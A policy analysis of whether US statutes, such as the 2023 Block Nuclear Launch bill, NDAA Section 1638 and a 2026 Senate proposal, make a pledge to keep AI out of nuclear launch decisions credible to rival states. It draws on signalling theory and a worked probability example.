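A statute also both sinks costs and ties hands. Its sponsors use up floor time and favors to pass it, and a later president faces legal and political consequences for breaking it. Passage takes little of either when the clause is part of an NDAA, so a law on nuclear AI would have to persuade mostly by tying hands. But the consequences would come from judges, auditors and committee members more than from the voters in Fearon's account, and a foreign government may find it harder to guess how much a president fears these officials.

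### Reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon's leader wants to look willing to fight, whereas a government that pledges restraint wants to look trustworthy. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that looking trustworthy is systematically harder. In both cases, a good signal has to burden a dishonest sender but need not burden an honest one. Threats often meet that standard, since a promise to defend an ally is no burden to a leader who intends to keep it. Reassuring gestures usually burden honest senders too. A state that scraps missiles to show goodwill is weaker afterward even if its goodwill is real, so honest states also hesitate, which makes them hard to distinguish from dishonest ones.

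A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons does better on this test than most reassuring gestures, because only a government that wants to automate its arsenal gives up much by accepting it. This holds only as long as an honest government is sure it will never need a faster response.

Yoder's other two obstacles are more troublesome. The first is that a rising state may behave well because it is still weak, so its conduct today is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Technology creates a similar problem, because a government can easily give up machine launch while machines are bad at judging an attack, and rivals learn little from this about what it would want if machines became good at it. The second obstacle is that rivals may struggle to tell which concern lies behind a cooperative act. If Congress bans machine launch because it fears American software errors, Beijing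 learns nothing about American intentions toward China. That may not matter much for this pledge, because a government that distrusts its own software has a reason to keep the promise whatever it thinks of China.

### Martin on weak commitments

The penalty for breaking a promise is often too small to stop everyone. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, builds a model on this fact, and a draft, Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, sets out the payoffs in full. In the model, one state decides whether to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization. A second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first, which finally keeps its word or cheats. The first state may be reliable or unreliable, and the second can't tell which. Both types are tempted to cheat, but the reliable type gains more from cooperation.

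In a made-up example, cheating is worth 8 to either type, while cooperation is worth 6 to the reliable type and 2 to the unreliable one. Without an institution, both types would cheat, so the second state refuses to cooperate and neither state gains anything.

If the institution imposes a penalty of 7 on cheats, cheating is worth only 1, and both types keep their word. Martin calls this a strong commitment. With a penalty of 4, cheating is worth 4, so the reliable type still cooperates and the unreliable type cheats. This is a weak commitment, and Martin thinks most real institutions are like it. Alliances are one example. Martin cites a count by Brett Ashley Leeds in which members broke their commitments in about a quarter of wartime cases. When a state gives up nothing to join a weak institution, both types join, so the second state can't tell from membership which type it faces.

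An entry cost can solve the problem, much as the effort of getting a treaty approved does in Martin's earlier model. With these payoffs, the cost must be between 4, the most the unreliable type can gain by joining and cheating, and 6, the most the reliable type can gain by cooperating. Martin stresses that members who misjudge the cost will either admit cheats or drive away good partners.

The members of an institution can decide how hard it is to join, and Martin expects them to make it harder when a newcomer could gain a lot by cheating later. China has no such influence over how hard it is to pass an American statute. That depends on committee politics in Washington, where nobody sets the difficulty with China's doubts in mind.

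Studies of real agreements disagree about how much signing constrains governments, apart from existing differences between those that sign and those that don't. Martin's draft describes Jana von Stein's 2005 study of an International Monetary Fund article whose signatories promise to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that the article separated governments that could easily comply from those that couldn't, and that signing it had little further effect.

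The International Criminal Court gives more support to the idea that legal commitments constrain governments. In a paper for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a law seminar at New York University, Beth Simmons and Allison Danner examined which states had joined. Among countries with recent civil conflict, autocracies with little accountability were more likely to join than democracies, other things being equal. If joining merely identified well-behaved governments, one would expect democracies to be more likely to join. Ratification was also associated with tentative steps toward less violence in the countries whose promises were otherwise hardest to believe. But the court has a prosecutor who can open cases without any government's permission, and no outside prosecutor would enforce an American law on nuclear command.

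### A worked example

A small calculation shows how selection and constraint combine. All its numbers are invented, and only the way they fit together is meant seriously.

Let *q* be the chance that the government prefers restraint, in which case it keeps the pledge with or without a law. Let *d* be the chance that the law stops a government that would rather break the pledge. Then

chance that the pledge is kept = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

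A law stops an unwilling government only if Congress does not repeal it, the president does not find a lawful way around it, and officials obey it. So *d* is the product of three chances, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. Then *d* is only 0.28, even though none of the three is below 0.5. If *q* is 0.6, the chance that the pledge is kept is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.71.

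An executive pledge has some restraining force too, since dropping it may embarrass a president. If its *d* is 0.05, the total is 0.62.

The rival has to decide whether 0.71 is enough. Suppose it gains 1 if both sides show restraint and loses 2 if it shows restraint and the United States cheats. At a probability *p* that the pledge is kept, its expected gain is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds, or about 0.67. Martin's model sets the threshold the same way, by dividing the possible loss by the sum of the loss and the gain. The executive pledge alone is below this threshold, but adding the statute raises the probability above it. If the chance of obedience drops from 0.7 to 0.3 while the text of the statute stays the same, *d* falls to 0.12 and the total to 0.65, so the rival acts as it would have without the law.

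So far the law has left *q* unchanged. To add selection, suppose that of 100 possible American governments, 60 prefer restraint and 40 don't. Each restrained government has a 0.6 chance of enacting the law, and each of the others has a 0.2 chance, perhaps because the law is attached to a bill they need. Then 36 restrained governments and 8 others enact it. A rival that sees the law pass knows it is dealing with one of those 44, so *q* rises from 0.6 to 36/44, or about 0.82. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

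A law that is easy to pass changes *q* much less. If restrained governments have a 0.9 chance of enacting it and others have a 0.8 chance, 54 restrained governments and 32 others enact it, and *q* rises only to 0.63.

| Case | *q* | *d* | Chance that the pledge is kept | Enough for the rival (0.67)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pledge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 | No |
| Statute, constraint only | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 | Yes |
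| Same statute, obedience cut to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.65 | No |
| Statute that is hard to pass | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Statute that is easy to pass | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | Yes |

With these numbers, selection can reassure the rival more than constraint can. A law that is hard to pass brings *q* to 0.82, which would satisfy the rival even if the law never restrained anyone. If the law is easy to pass, it can reassure the rival only through enforcement.

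Selection also means that a failed bill can weaken the pledge, which supporters of such bills seldom mention. If the hard law fails to pass, the rival is left with 24 restrained governments and 32 others, and *q* drops to 0.43. If the easy law fails, the numbers are 6 and 8, which also gives 0.43. Rejecting an easy law would therefore alarm the rival as much as rejecting a hard one, even though passing it would reassure the rival very little. Members of Congress who force a vote on a bill that lacks the support to pass could make the pledge less believable, at least if the rival thinks the bill lost on its merits and not because of an unrelated dispute.

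With *d* at 0.28, constraint alone changes the rival's decision only in a narrow range, when *q* is between about 0.54 and 0.65. Below that range the rival stays suspicious despite the law, and above it the executive pledge would have been enough. If the rival would lose 9 instead of 2 by being cheated, it needs a probability of 0.9 that the pledge will be kept. With *q* at 0.6, the law would then have to stop an unwilling government three times out of four. A rival that thinks its survival depends on the pledge being kept could easily demand more assurance than any statute can provide.

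### How strong is the temptation to automate?

The value of *q* depends on how much an American government might want a machine to handle a nuclear response. Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known case for such a machine in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They worried about what they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Submarine missiles cut that to about 15 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. New Russian weapons were also harder to detect, so a president might have no time to decide.

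Under their proposal, the president would choose the responses ahead of time. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the appropriate response from the approved list, and order it. They recognized that this went beyond Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, because the American system would assess the attack on its own.

Lowther and McGiffin offered three other options. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to react as Washington and became readier to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI had failed many times, and that a machine can't learn nuclear war through repeated play, as one had learned the board game Go. They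 said that choosing among the options was not their main concern.

The reaction was mostly hostile. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the idea as giving AI control of the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gave the most detailed rebuttal, arguing that the new weapons had changed little. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the president more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo can't reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched off the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades.

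O'Brien's second objection was that in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry the rest of the data. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but a launch system might not be able to tell whether an attack it detected was real. O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until the missile crisis was over. But O'Brien thought the launch decision should stay with people, and that there were cheaper ways to protect it, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines, or a presidential plane that can refuel in the air.

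Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options. Lowther also predicted that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technology its leaders now rule out, because "fear and self-interest trump morality". Lowther expected AI to overcome many of its limits within ten years, and that forecast has held up better than the doubts about it. O'Brien still has the stronger argument on launch, because a better model can't recover the data a destroyed satellite would have collected.

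States may also be tempted to automate nuclear retaliation because it could strengthen deterrence, apart from any gain in speed. If a machine will retaliate whatever the president feels at the time, an enemy has less reason to test the president's nerve, an argument that War on the Rocks traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. An automatic response is the purest form of tying one's hands, so a ban on machine launch is a promise not to tie them in this way.

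Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments need such a promise, arguing that states avoid tying their hands when war is at stake because they fear being dragged into the wrong one. They prefer sunk costs, which make a threat more believable but still let the state back down. By Reiter's account, no state, including the Soviet Union, has tried to strengthen a threat by letting a computer start a war. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to a lower-level official if contact with the leadership was lost, so a person remained in the chain.

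U.S. Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has taken the same position since 2024. That August, its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told reporters that the command did not let AI authorize nuclear operations, although China and Russia might not observe the same limit (The Washington Times, 2024). In October he said that AI would improve decisions but "we must never allow" it to make them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). A few days after the Lima statement, he went further and promised that the headquarters would never have a machine like the one that controls the missiles in the film *WarGames* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *STRATCOM Boss*).

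Cotton was just as clear that he wanted AI elsewhere in the system. The command was exploring "all possible technologies" to modernize nuclear command and control, according to 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*, and Cotton called AI a force multiplier. Air Force and Space Force officials hope it will speed up decisions and the delivery of orders. They say a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use, but they want people "in or at least on the loop", as TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports. That wording is looser than Cotton's, since a human on the loop doesn't have to approve what the machine does.

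The interest has continued. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that staff of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, went to Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026 to discuss their work on AI in nuclear command. Early warning is one likely use for AI. Warning systems already use some automation to detect and track launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to change how they process, verify and present information.

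The temptation, then, looks weak on launch itself. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment there. If that is right, *q* may be around 0.95. An executive pledge then gives the rival a probability of about 0.95, and a statute with *d* at 0.28 raises it to about 0.96. Selection adds almost nothing, because nearly every government would be willing to pass the law. Beijing may start from a much lower *q*, since a general could give the same assurances even if they were false, but a law that is easy to pass would do little to raise it.

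### A law for later governments

Supporters of a law can reasonably reply that it is aimed at later governments, which may have different wishes. Constitutions work on the same principle. Ginsburg's *Locking in Democracy* describes them as acts of self-binding, by which the drafters restrict what future politicians can do. A ban on torture, for example, is useful even if the people who wrote it had no plans to torture anyone, because it also binds their successors.

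Suppose *q* is 0.95 for the present government but 0.6 for the one in office ten years from now, after the kind of arms competition that Lowther predicts. A statute that adds about 0.01 today would add 0.09 then, raising the chance that the pledge is kept from 0.62 to 0.71. Congress can also pass it more easily now, while no president or contractor has much to lose. The law would be more informative if Congress waited until the temptation was strong, but by then it might be impossible to pass.

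The weakness of this reply is that a statute is easier to undo than a constitution. Whatever makes a later president want machine launch, such as a new Russian missile, will probably frighten Congress too. If such a scare cuts the chance that the law escapes repeal from 0.8 to 0.3, *d* drops to about 0.11 and the total to 0.64, which is again too low for the rival. Lawyers and officers may also be more willing to look for exceptions during the scare, so all three chances could fall together when the rival most needs them to be high.

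A ban on funding automated launch systems would be a more lasting restraint than a ban on automated launch alone. Even if Congress panicked and repealed it, no automated system would be ready to switch on.

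## What Congress wrote about AI and nuclear weapons from 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, three Democrats and one Republican in Congress proposed a bill to bar funding for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The Democrats were Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and the Republican was Representative Ken Buck of Colorado. The bill died without a vote. In December 2024, Congress instead passed a statement of policy, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. It has far less legal force than the bill would have had, but it covers some uses of AI that the bill left out.

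### The 2023 bill

The sponsors wanted to bind later governments. In a press release reprinted by the Framingham Source, a local Massachusetts news site, they promised to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. They accepted the existing policy, which the bill would have written into law, as Musto (2023) reported in *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation to keep artificial intelligence away*. They also did not oppose military AI in general. Buck said that it could be appropriate for national security, but that using it to launch nuclear weapons "without a human chain of command and control" was reckless, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023).

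The Senate text of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (Markey, Warren and colleagues, 2023) begins with nine findings. Congress uses findings to explain why it is acting. They create no duties, though a court may consult them if the rest of a law is unclear. One finding quotes the human-control pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Another cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had set up, which wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. That is the bill's only mention of rivals. Most of the other findings concern the protection of civilians and the laws of war, including a claim by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack compassion and mercy.

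Two of the findings are weak. One quotes a weapons convention on the "placement" of weapons that cause excessive civilian harm, but those words come from the convention's rules on mines and booby traps. The other quotes the nuclear clause of the State Department's declaration on military AI, a clause the department deleted nine months later.

The findings precede a sense of Congress that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The one-sentence funding bar that follows would have prohibited spending federal money "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. It would have applied to money for "any fiscal year", so supporters would not have had to renew it.

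The weak point is the verb "use", because a bar on spending money to use a system arguably doesn't cover designing, buying or testing one. The clause's heading has the slightly broader word "deploy", but a heading can't override the text beneath it. On the narrow reading, the Pentagon could have spent years building an automatic launch system and broken the law only when it switched the system on. The bill would then have lost the main advantage of a funding bar over a plain ban, which is that it takes effect early.

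The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in the bill's title and in the sense of Congress, but not in the funding ban. The ban's scope depends on Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The ban would therefore cover a crude automatic trigger with no AI in it, but not a model used to alert the president that an attack is under way, because the model isn't a weapon.

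The same definition limits the words on target selection, which would otherwise seem to cover planning. The bar would apply to an uncrewed bomber that chose its own target and then released a nuclear bomb, but not to software that tracks mobile missile launchers and gives planners a list of targets, because that software can select targets but can't attack them.

The bill adopts the directive's definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later narrow the law by rewriting the directive. This safeguard would have mattered in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

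The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use. This definition is stricter than the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite in *The NDAA*, reads that standard as allowing a weapon to operate by itself once a person has assessed the situation and decided to deploy it.

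However, the bill does not define "control" itself. A president who has four minutes to respond to a warning and approves the top option on a list drawn up by an AI model has, in a legal sense, chosen the target. The definition sets no minimum for how much the president must know or how much time they must have to think.

The bill has no waiver, so even a president who claimed an emergency would have needed a new law to spend the money lawfully. It requires no reports and sets no penalty of its own, but the Antideficiency Act would have applied to any official who knowingly violated the spending ban.

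### Attempts to attach it to a larger bill

The sponsors also tried to get the bill's substance into larger bills. In June 2023, Lieu's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) proposed adding a section to the House's draft of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. The section required the secretary of defense to ensure that no nuclear weapon could be launched without meaningful human control, and it kept the bill's definition of that phrase.

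This measure was a different kind of restraint because it put a duty on the secretary. Such a duty applies in peacetime, when the Pentagon designs its procedures, and covers every nuclear weapon, whether or not its launch system meets the directive's definition. The measure drew support from both parties. Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* lists two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani and Zachary Nunn, among the backers, alongside Democrats as far apart politically as Seth Moulton and Rashida Tlaib.

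On July 10, Lieu's (2023) revised *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* kept the duty but dropped the definition, so the secretary could have decided what "meaningful" meant, and a later secretary could have decided differently. That week Markey filed language based on the bill as an amendment to the Senate's NDAA. He offered more than a dozen amendments, most of them on other nuclear matters.

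In September, Lieu (2023) proposed a narrower version in *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported*, an amendment to the defense appropriations bill. It would have barred the use of that act's money to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The version from five months earlier was a permanent bar with two definitions. The amendment was a single sentence that defined no terms and didn't mention target selection, and it would have needed renewing every year because it didn't apply to later years' money.

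None of these texts became law. In December 2024 Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems", in Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists one Senate action on the bill, its introduction on May 1, 2023. The Senate bill had three cosponsors, none of them Republican. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, marks the bill as defunct.

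A rival should infer little about members' views on restraint from this bill's failure, because thousands of bills die in every Congress when nobody schedules a vote on them. A recorded vote against the bill would have been more worrying.

In legislation for fiscal 2024, Congress required the Pentagon's policy office to brief certain lawmakers whenever it changes Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). The office must give the briefing within 30 days of the change and explain the reasons for it. The Pentagon can still change the directive as it likes, and Congress learns of the change only afterward.

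### From "in the loop" to "positive human actions"

The following year, Section 1627 of the House's version of the fiscal 2025 NDAA declared it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions. The Senate's version had nothing similar, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary*. Because the House text was already a statement of policy, the two chambers had to decide whether to make a declaration and how to word it, not whether to enact a ban.

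Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise without a formal conference committee, released it on December 7, 2024, and offered it as an amendment to an unrelated bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. The compromise kept the House section, renumbered it 1638, and replaced "human in the loop" with "positive human actions". Liang (2025) judged in *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* that the negotiators had "significantly changed" the House wording, which had mirrored the Biden administration's. The House passed the act 281 to 140, the Senate passed it 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on December 23.

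Readers could easily miss the change. *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Section 1638 as affirming the "in the loop" policy and only afterward notes that the compromise modified the statement.

The negotiators may have changed the wording to encourage AI in early warning and planning without promising to keep a person in every important step. They added a sense of Congress that welcomes AI in both areas, whereas "in the loop" had come with a promise about the actions that inform the president's decision, which is what warning and planning do. They may also just have preferred an older military vocabulary. The Pentagon's safety standards for nuclear weapons have long required "positive measures" against accidental or unauthorized launch.

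Martin argued that a legislature makes a commitment more credible when it takes part through open and settled procedures. Congress only partly met that condition in writing Section 1638. A foreign embassy could compare the House text with the final one and see what had changed. But the negotiators worked in private, and both chambers then voted on a bill that also covered military pay, submarines and missile defense, so the vote counts are almost useless for measuring support for this clause. The timing was also awkward, because Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the "decision" to use nuclear weapons three weeks before the compromise appeared, and the new text contains no such promise.

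Encode gives a more triumphant account of the same events. It says it helped develop key aspects of the section, worked with the armed services committees' offices in both chambers, and led a coalition of former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts. It credits Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs with championing the measure in Congress. This account is plausible, but Encode was describing its own success and did not specify which words it supplied. Encode also overstates the result by saying the measure ensures that final authorization stays under human control, when the section only declares that it should.

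### What Section 1638 covers

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces both parts of the section. Part (a), the sense of Congress, lists opportunities for AI, such as more secure communications and warning networks, more efficient planning and better computer models of aging warheads. It also calls for care so that AI does not make the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

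In part (b), the statement of policy, Congress declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons systems, the checking of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...".

"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", because American drafters use "shall" to create a duty and "should" to recommend. The word "compromise" requires someone to judge whether new software damages a safeguard or merely changes it, and the section leaves that judgment to the executive branch. The section also doesn't define "safeguards". In arms control the word often means international inspections of nuclear material, but here it seems to mean the technical and procedural protections against a mistaken or unauthorized launch.

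The phrase "positive human actions" has more substance. An action is positive if somebody has to do something, such as turn a key or enter a code, so failing to object doesn't count. A system that would launch unless an officer stopped it within two minutes would keep a human "on the loop" but violate this principle. The statute is firmer here than the position of the Air Force and Space Force officials who wanted people "in or at least on the loop".

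The principle in section 1638 applies only to "execution", the steps that follow a presidential decision, and leaves out the "informing" that the 2022 pledge also covered. It presupposes that the president decides, but doesn't require the president to do so at the time, using information that a person has checked. It also omits the pledge's phrases "in all cases" and "all actions critical to", so a single human action between the order and the launch might satisfy it.

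### How the two texts compare

| | 2023 bill (never enacted) | Section 1638 (law since December 23, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Funding bar, plus a sense of Congress | Statement of policy, plus a sense of Congress |
| Acts covered | Using an autonomous weapons system outside meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch | Any use of AI that compromises how weapons work, how crews check orders, or the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions |
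| Definitions | "Autonomous weapons system" and "meaningful human control" | None |
| Exceptions | None | None, though "should" leaves room for them |
| Reporting | None | None |
| Penalty | None of its own, but the Antideficiency Act would apply | None |
| Duration | Permanent | Permanent |

The table below applies these texts and the 2022 pledge to particular systems, based only on their wording, to show more of how they differ.

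| System | 2022 pledge | 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles with no crew involved | Breaks the pledge | Unlawful to spend money using it | Contrary to policy but lawful |
| Software detects an attack and orders a response that the president approved years earlier, and crews turn the keys | Breaks the pledge | Probably lawful | Arguably consistent with policy |
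| A model ranks the options and the president picks one | Allowed if a person stays involved in the ranking | Lawful | Consistent with policy |
| Software alone checks whether a launch order is genuine | Breaks the pledge if the check counts as critical | Probably lawful | Contrary to policy if the check becomes less reliable |

Only the executive pledge clearly rules out the second system, which is close to the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019. The 2023 bill would probably not have covered it, because a system that needs a crew to turn the keys can't attack by itself and so falls outside the directive's definition. Section 1638 might allow it too, because the crews would be taking positive human actions to carry out a decision by the president, even though the president had made that decision years before and a machine had chosen the moment.

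Section 1638 handles the last system better than the bill does, because it covers machines that could corrupt an order on its way to the crews as well as machines that fire weapons. This is a meaningful addition for a rival that fears an accidental launch more than a deliberate one, at least as a statement of what Washington wants.

Chiba and colleagues' work on alliances suggested that a democracy would write either a firm but narrow promise or a weak one. The bill was firm and narrow, but Congress instead enacted Section 1638, which is weak and somewhat broader.

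### What the fiscal 2026 act added

The next NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, authorized full funding for modernizing the nuclear command and communications network, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Deterrence Legislative Summary*. The act does not appear to add a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) covers the act's main nuclear provisions and lists none on AI in command and control. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) surveys the act's AI clauses and mentions no limit on nuclear launch.

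Some of the act's changes could matter indirectly. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* that the Nuclear Weapons Council, made up of five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the agency that makes warheads, gained the power to review the military departments' plans and budgets every year. Those departments buy much of the equipment for nuclear command, so the council may now be better placed to notice when AI becomes part of it. The Pentagon must also write a security policy for all the AI it uses. The policy must cover dangers such as poisoned data, and it would apply to warning software too.

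A separate requirement to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems may miss the nuclear ones. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year inside the department, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that this excludes powerful tools that few people use in high-stakes settings. A program that helps a handful of officers judge an incoming attack would be one such tool. The act also requires a committee on advanced AI, which must propose guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making" in a report due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee.

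The clearest change concerned Directive 3000.09, which lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the reviews that an autonomous weapon normally has to pass if there is an urgent military need. The new act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Congress put this duty in the US Code and applied it to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid the requirement by issuing the same rules under a new number.

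The notice must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to notify Congress again if a waiver runs past its expected end. Congress would learn up to a month afterward that the Pentagon had skipped the review of an autonomous weapon, and a foreign government might never learn of it.

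This, together with the duty to brief Congress on changes to the directive and a separate duty to report every year through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons, gives Congress a fairly complete view of how the Pentagon applies the directive. But none of these duties limits what the Pentagon can do, and like the directive, they leave out software that doesn't fire weapons.

Congress was willing to write binding rules on other subjects. The fiscal 2026 act forbids the Pentagon to use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with waivers for purposes such as research. It also made permanent, in the US Code, a requirement that the United States deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that Congress had renewed this requirement every year since fiscal 2017. The previous year's act, which contains Section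 1638, barred spending to retire a low-yield submarine warhead and restricted the dismantling of the country's largest bomb. Congress thus used binding language to stop a president from cutting the nuclear arsenal, but used "should" when the subject was restraint.

### Whether Section 1638 binds more than the pledge

The statute has a clear advantage over the pledge because it stays in force even when people rarely talk about it. A Pentagon lawyer who reviews a plan for automated launch can cite it, and a senator can ask a general about it at a hearing. An official who wanted to go ahead would have to explain why the plan did not contradict the law, and in a large bureaucracy that extra work can delay a project for years.

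If a president adopted a policy of letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which the sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted to prevent, the government could pay for the system and switch it on without violating Section 1638. The section would not require anyone to tell Congress. The statute is also narrower than the pledge, which the Trump administration renewed in May 2026. It does not cover the pledge's promise about warning and advice, which still depends on the executive branch keeping its word.

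In the worked example, with a 0.6 chance that the government prefers restraint, a law would have to stop an unwilling government about one time in six for the rival to be confident enough to show restraint itself. The executive pledge stopped one only one time in twenty. Section 1638 probably does a little better, but a clause that imposes no duty, reporting requirement or penalty seems unlikely to do three times as well. Rivals could also learn little from its passage, because it was part of a large defense bill. A suspicious reader in Beijing might even learn more from the wording that negotiators removed.

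The statute's greater durability is also less secure than it looks. Under an earlier statement of policy, the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence, not missile defense, to deal with large missile attacks by its strongest rivals. It was meant to ease Chinese and Russian fears that American defenses would one day neutralize their arsenals. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger missile shield. By December Congress had removed the assurance and adopted a policy that, as Liang notes, closely follows the president's order. Beijing and Moscow had months of warning, as Lipson's argument would predict, but Congress did nothing to slow the president. It made the change in a $901 billion defense bill, and another such bill is the most likely place for a future Congress to repeal Section 1638.

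## The prohibition proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Section 1647 of the committee's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 states that the secretary of defense "may not" use AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Section 1638, which became law eighteen months earlier, states only what AI "should not" do. Congress had not passed the new bill by December 7, 2026, and could still change or remove the clause.

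### The dispute with Anthropic

Congress returned to the subject because of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and kill people with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that it be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its limits, and the Pentagon broke with the company. The Pentagon said that it already observed the limits Anthropic sought, and that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy.

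Each side's position left something for Congress to do. A company's terms cover only its own product, and a department that dislikes them can go to a competitor. The Pentagon's assurance rested heavily on its own policies, which its leaders can rewrite. Neither of Anthropic's two limits specifically concerned nuclear launch, but human control there had even weaker legal protection, resting only on an executive pledge and the word "should" in Section 1638.

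The Pentagon's reply also affects what a rival could learn from a new law. A department that already observes a limit gives up very little when Congress writes it into law, so its acceptance would be weak evidence of its intentions.

### Five proposals and one committee text

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) on March 17. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed on June 2 with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California offered a proposal, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island put forward a bill on June 8. All of these sponsors are Democrats.

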